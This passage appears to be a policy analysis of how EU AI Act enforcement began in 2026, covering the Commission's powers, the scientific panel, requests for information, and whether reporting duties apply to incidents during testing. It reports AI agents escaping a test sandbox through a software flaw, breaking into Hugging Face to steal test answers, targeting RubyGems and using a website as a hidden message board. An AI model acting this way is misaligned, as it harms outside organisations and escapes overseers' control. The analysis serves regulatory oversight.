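*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

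That is close to Ebers's argument, though Meta had its own lawyers and its own reasons for wanting fewer duties. The company must still meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 that apply to its models. By refusing to sign the Code, it declined only one way of proving that it meets them.

xAI's choice is more surprising, since the chapter it signed is the longest and most demanding. The safety researchers' part of the Code was apparently easier for the company to accept than the part on copyright, where it faced rightsholders with established legal claims.

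### The powers that began in August 2026

The Commission gained four main powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches them to the relevant articles of the law.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several requests since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
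| 93 | Require corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A provider can also face a fine for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. This matters when the underlying duty is vague, because officials may struggle to prove that a risk assessment fell short of the state of the art but can easily prove that a company ignored a request.

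The powers are large for an evaluation unit of 36 people. According to Soares, the whole AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If more than 30 models exceed the compute threshold, there is about one safety official per model.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote for the Associated Press that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Soares reported that the 38 extra posts were only a Commission proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific about the procedure and probably more reliable.

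Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed an open letter with other groups before enforcement began, told Soares that officials should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Officials also faced opposing pressure from President Trump, who had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act.

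Outsiders can help the Office find cases. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that these companies can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The firm with the hiring tool could use this channel if the model's developer withheld the information that Article 53 requires, but it could not complain merely because the developer had never tested the model for bias in recruitment.

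The Commission's announcement also lists "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks that providers must address, alongside the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. This is broader than the chairs' request that enforcement cover only risks specific to the frontier. A general announcement is weak evidence of how officials will decide a case, but rights organisations can cite it.

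### The scientific panel

The scientific panel can send qualified alerts, ask the AI Office to request information from a provider, and help with evaluations. It held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on testing and evaluation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks, and Moës has led The Future Society, so people from the safety field hold the panel's two leading posts. This partly fits Haas's point about experts who join the administration, although the panel only advises the Commission, which makes the enforcement decisions.

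The Advisory Forum, which civil society was still waiting for in April, has also been set up. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as one of two co-chairs. CDT had led the criticism of the Code's treatment of discrimination, so those critics now also have an official role, though without the power to trigger an inquiry.

In October the panel's experts discussed the recent incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in more powerful models without adequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a formal alert.

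### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In his account, the Office expected companies to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or carried systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and appointed a representative in the EU. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to cover the subjects of its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions on Article 55.

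The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive requests because the Office had already been in close contact with them.

She gave more detail in two speeches in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests to the most advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

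The question on external evaluation bears on Ebers's objection because officials were now asking about a requirement that comes from the Code, not the AI Act. It is an ordinary question for a signatory, which promised to use outside evaluators. If officials asked a company that never signed, they would be basing their expectations of everyone partly on the Code, much as Ebers predicted. Even so, asking a company the question does not penalise it, and the Office may only want to know how far to trust the company's results.

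### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The requests followed a summer in which AI agents attacked real organisations. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company had reported the intrusion to the police. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from other systems.

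The models had been taking a cybersecurity test. Stan reported that they used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The incident was close to what safety researchers mean by both loss of control and cyber offence, two of the risks the Code requires providers to assess.

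Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform does not clearly fit this definition, though it might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights law if the agents obtained personal data.

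The Code is clearer here because it names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks involving a model. Signatories have five days to send a first report once they know the model was involved. OpenAI had signed the Code. Its drafters had covered the kind of event that worried safety researchers, while the legislators had adapted a definition designed for product accidents. But if a court reads the law's four categories strictly, the five-day deadline may be enforceable only as a promise the signatories made.

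OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts differ on how the EU first heard of the attack. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported.

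A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official's statement and Benifei's could both be partly true, because the AI Office may have known something it did not share with MEPs. If the official was right, Benifei's complaint about the blog post was wrong about the Office. But his wider point still holds, since on either account officials depended on the company to tell them.

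Two other cases show how much discretion that leaves. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The company had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

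Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a breach of the law, but the article says it is unclear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have reported only the case with obvious damage. A safety researcher would want reports of the others too, because an agent's failed attempt to break in is a useful warning. A near miss might not count as an incident under a definition based on results. Providers are expected under the Code to consider near misses when they look for risks, but it does not give the AI Office a right to be told of each one.

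### Does the law cover a model that escapes from a test?

Even the Hugging Face case may fall outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters argued that there was no clear duty to report the incident because the model that escaped had not been released and the test was internal. He called the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

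This reading leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models OpenAI had used. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already on sale in Europe. Its provider therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise concluded that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company that tests only unreleased models would have a much stronger case for not reporting an incident.

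Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission can go beyond reporting and investigate the companies' safety practices. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service. A Commission official accepted that the Office would not police the testing phase, but argued that the law becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny relayed both comments from Euronews, along with the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

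Scannell can rely on the plain words of the exemption, while the Commission can cite Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The two provisions are fairly easy to reconcile for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to explain why a duty on providers of marketed models applies at all. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the law uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident awkwardly.

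Product-safety law can usually ignore this problem, because an untested toaster in a factory endangers few people outside it. But a capable AI agent can do damage while it is being tested for danger. Partly for that reason, safety researchers had asked for evaluation before release, and the Code has signatories assess risks while a model is still in development. However, the Code cannot extend the law to activities that legislators exempted. If Scannell is right, companies can choose how far to honour their commitments to assess risks during development.

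### What the Commission has done since

In early October, the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Anthropic had disclosed on 31 July that its models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

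The Commission's questions became more specific in November, and they were ones a safety researcher would ask. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer.

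Several organisations thought this too slow. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, The Future Society, two other groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

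In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but no formal proceedings had begun. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers.

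The Commission has not announced a finding or a fine against either company. In the one known lawsuit over the intrusion, a non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, so the company could argue that it cannot be fined for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that inadequate safeguards had continued after that date. OpenAI could challenge any fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges would then have to decide whether the testing exemption still protects a company whose model has left the test.
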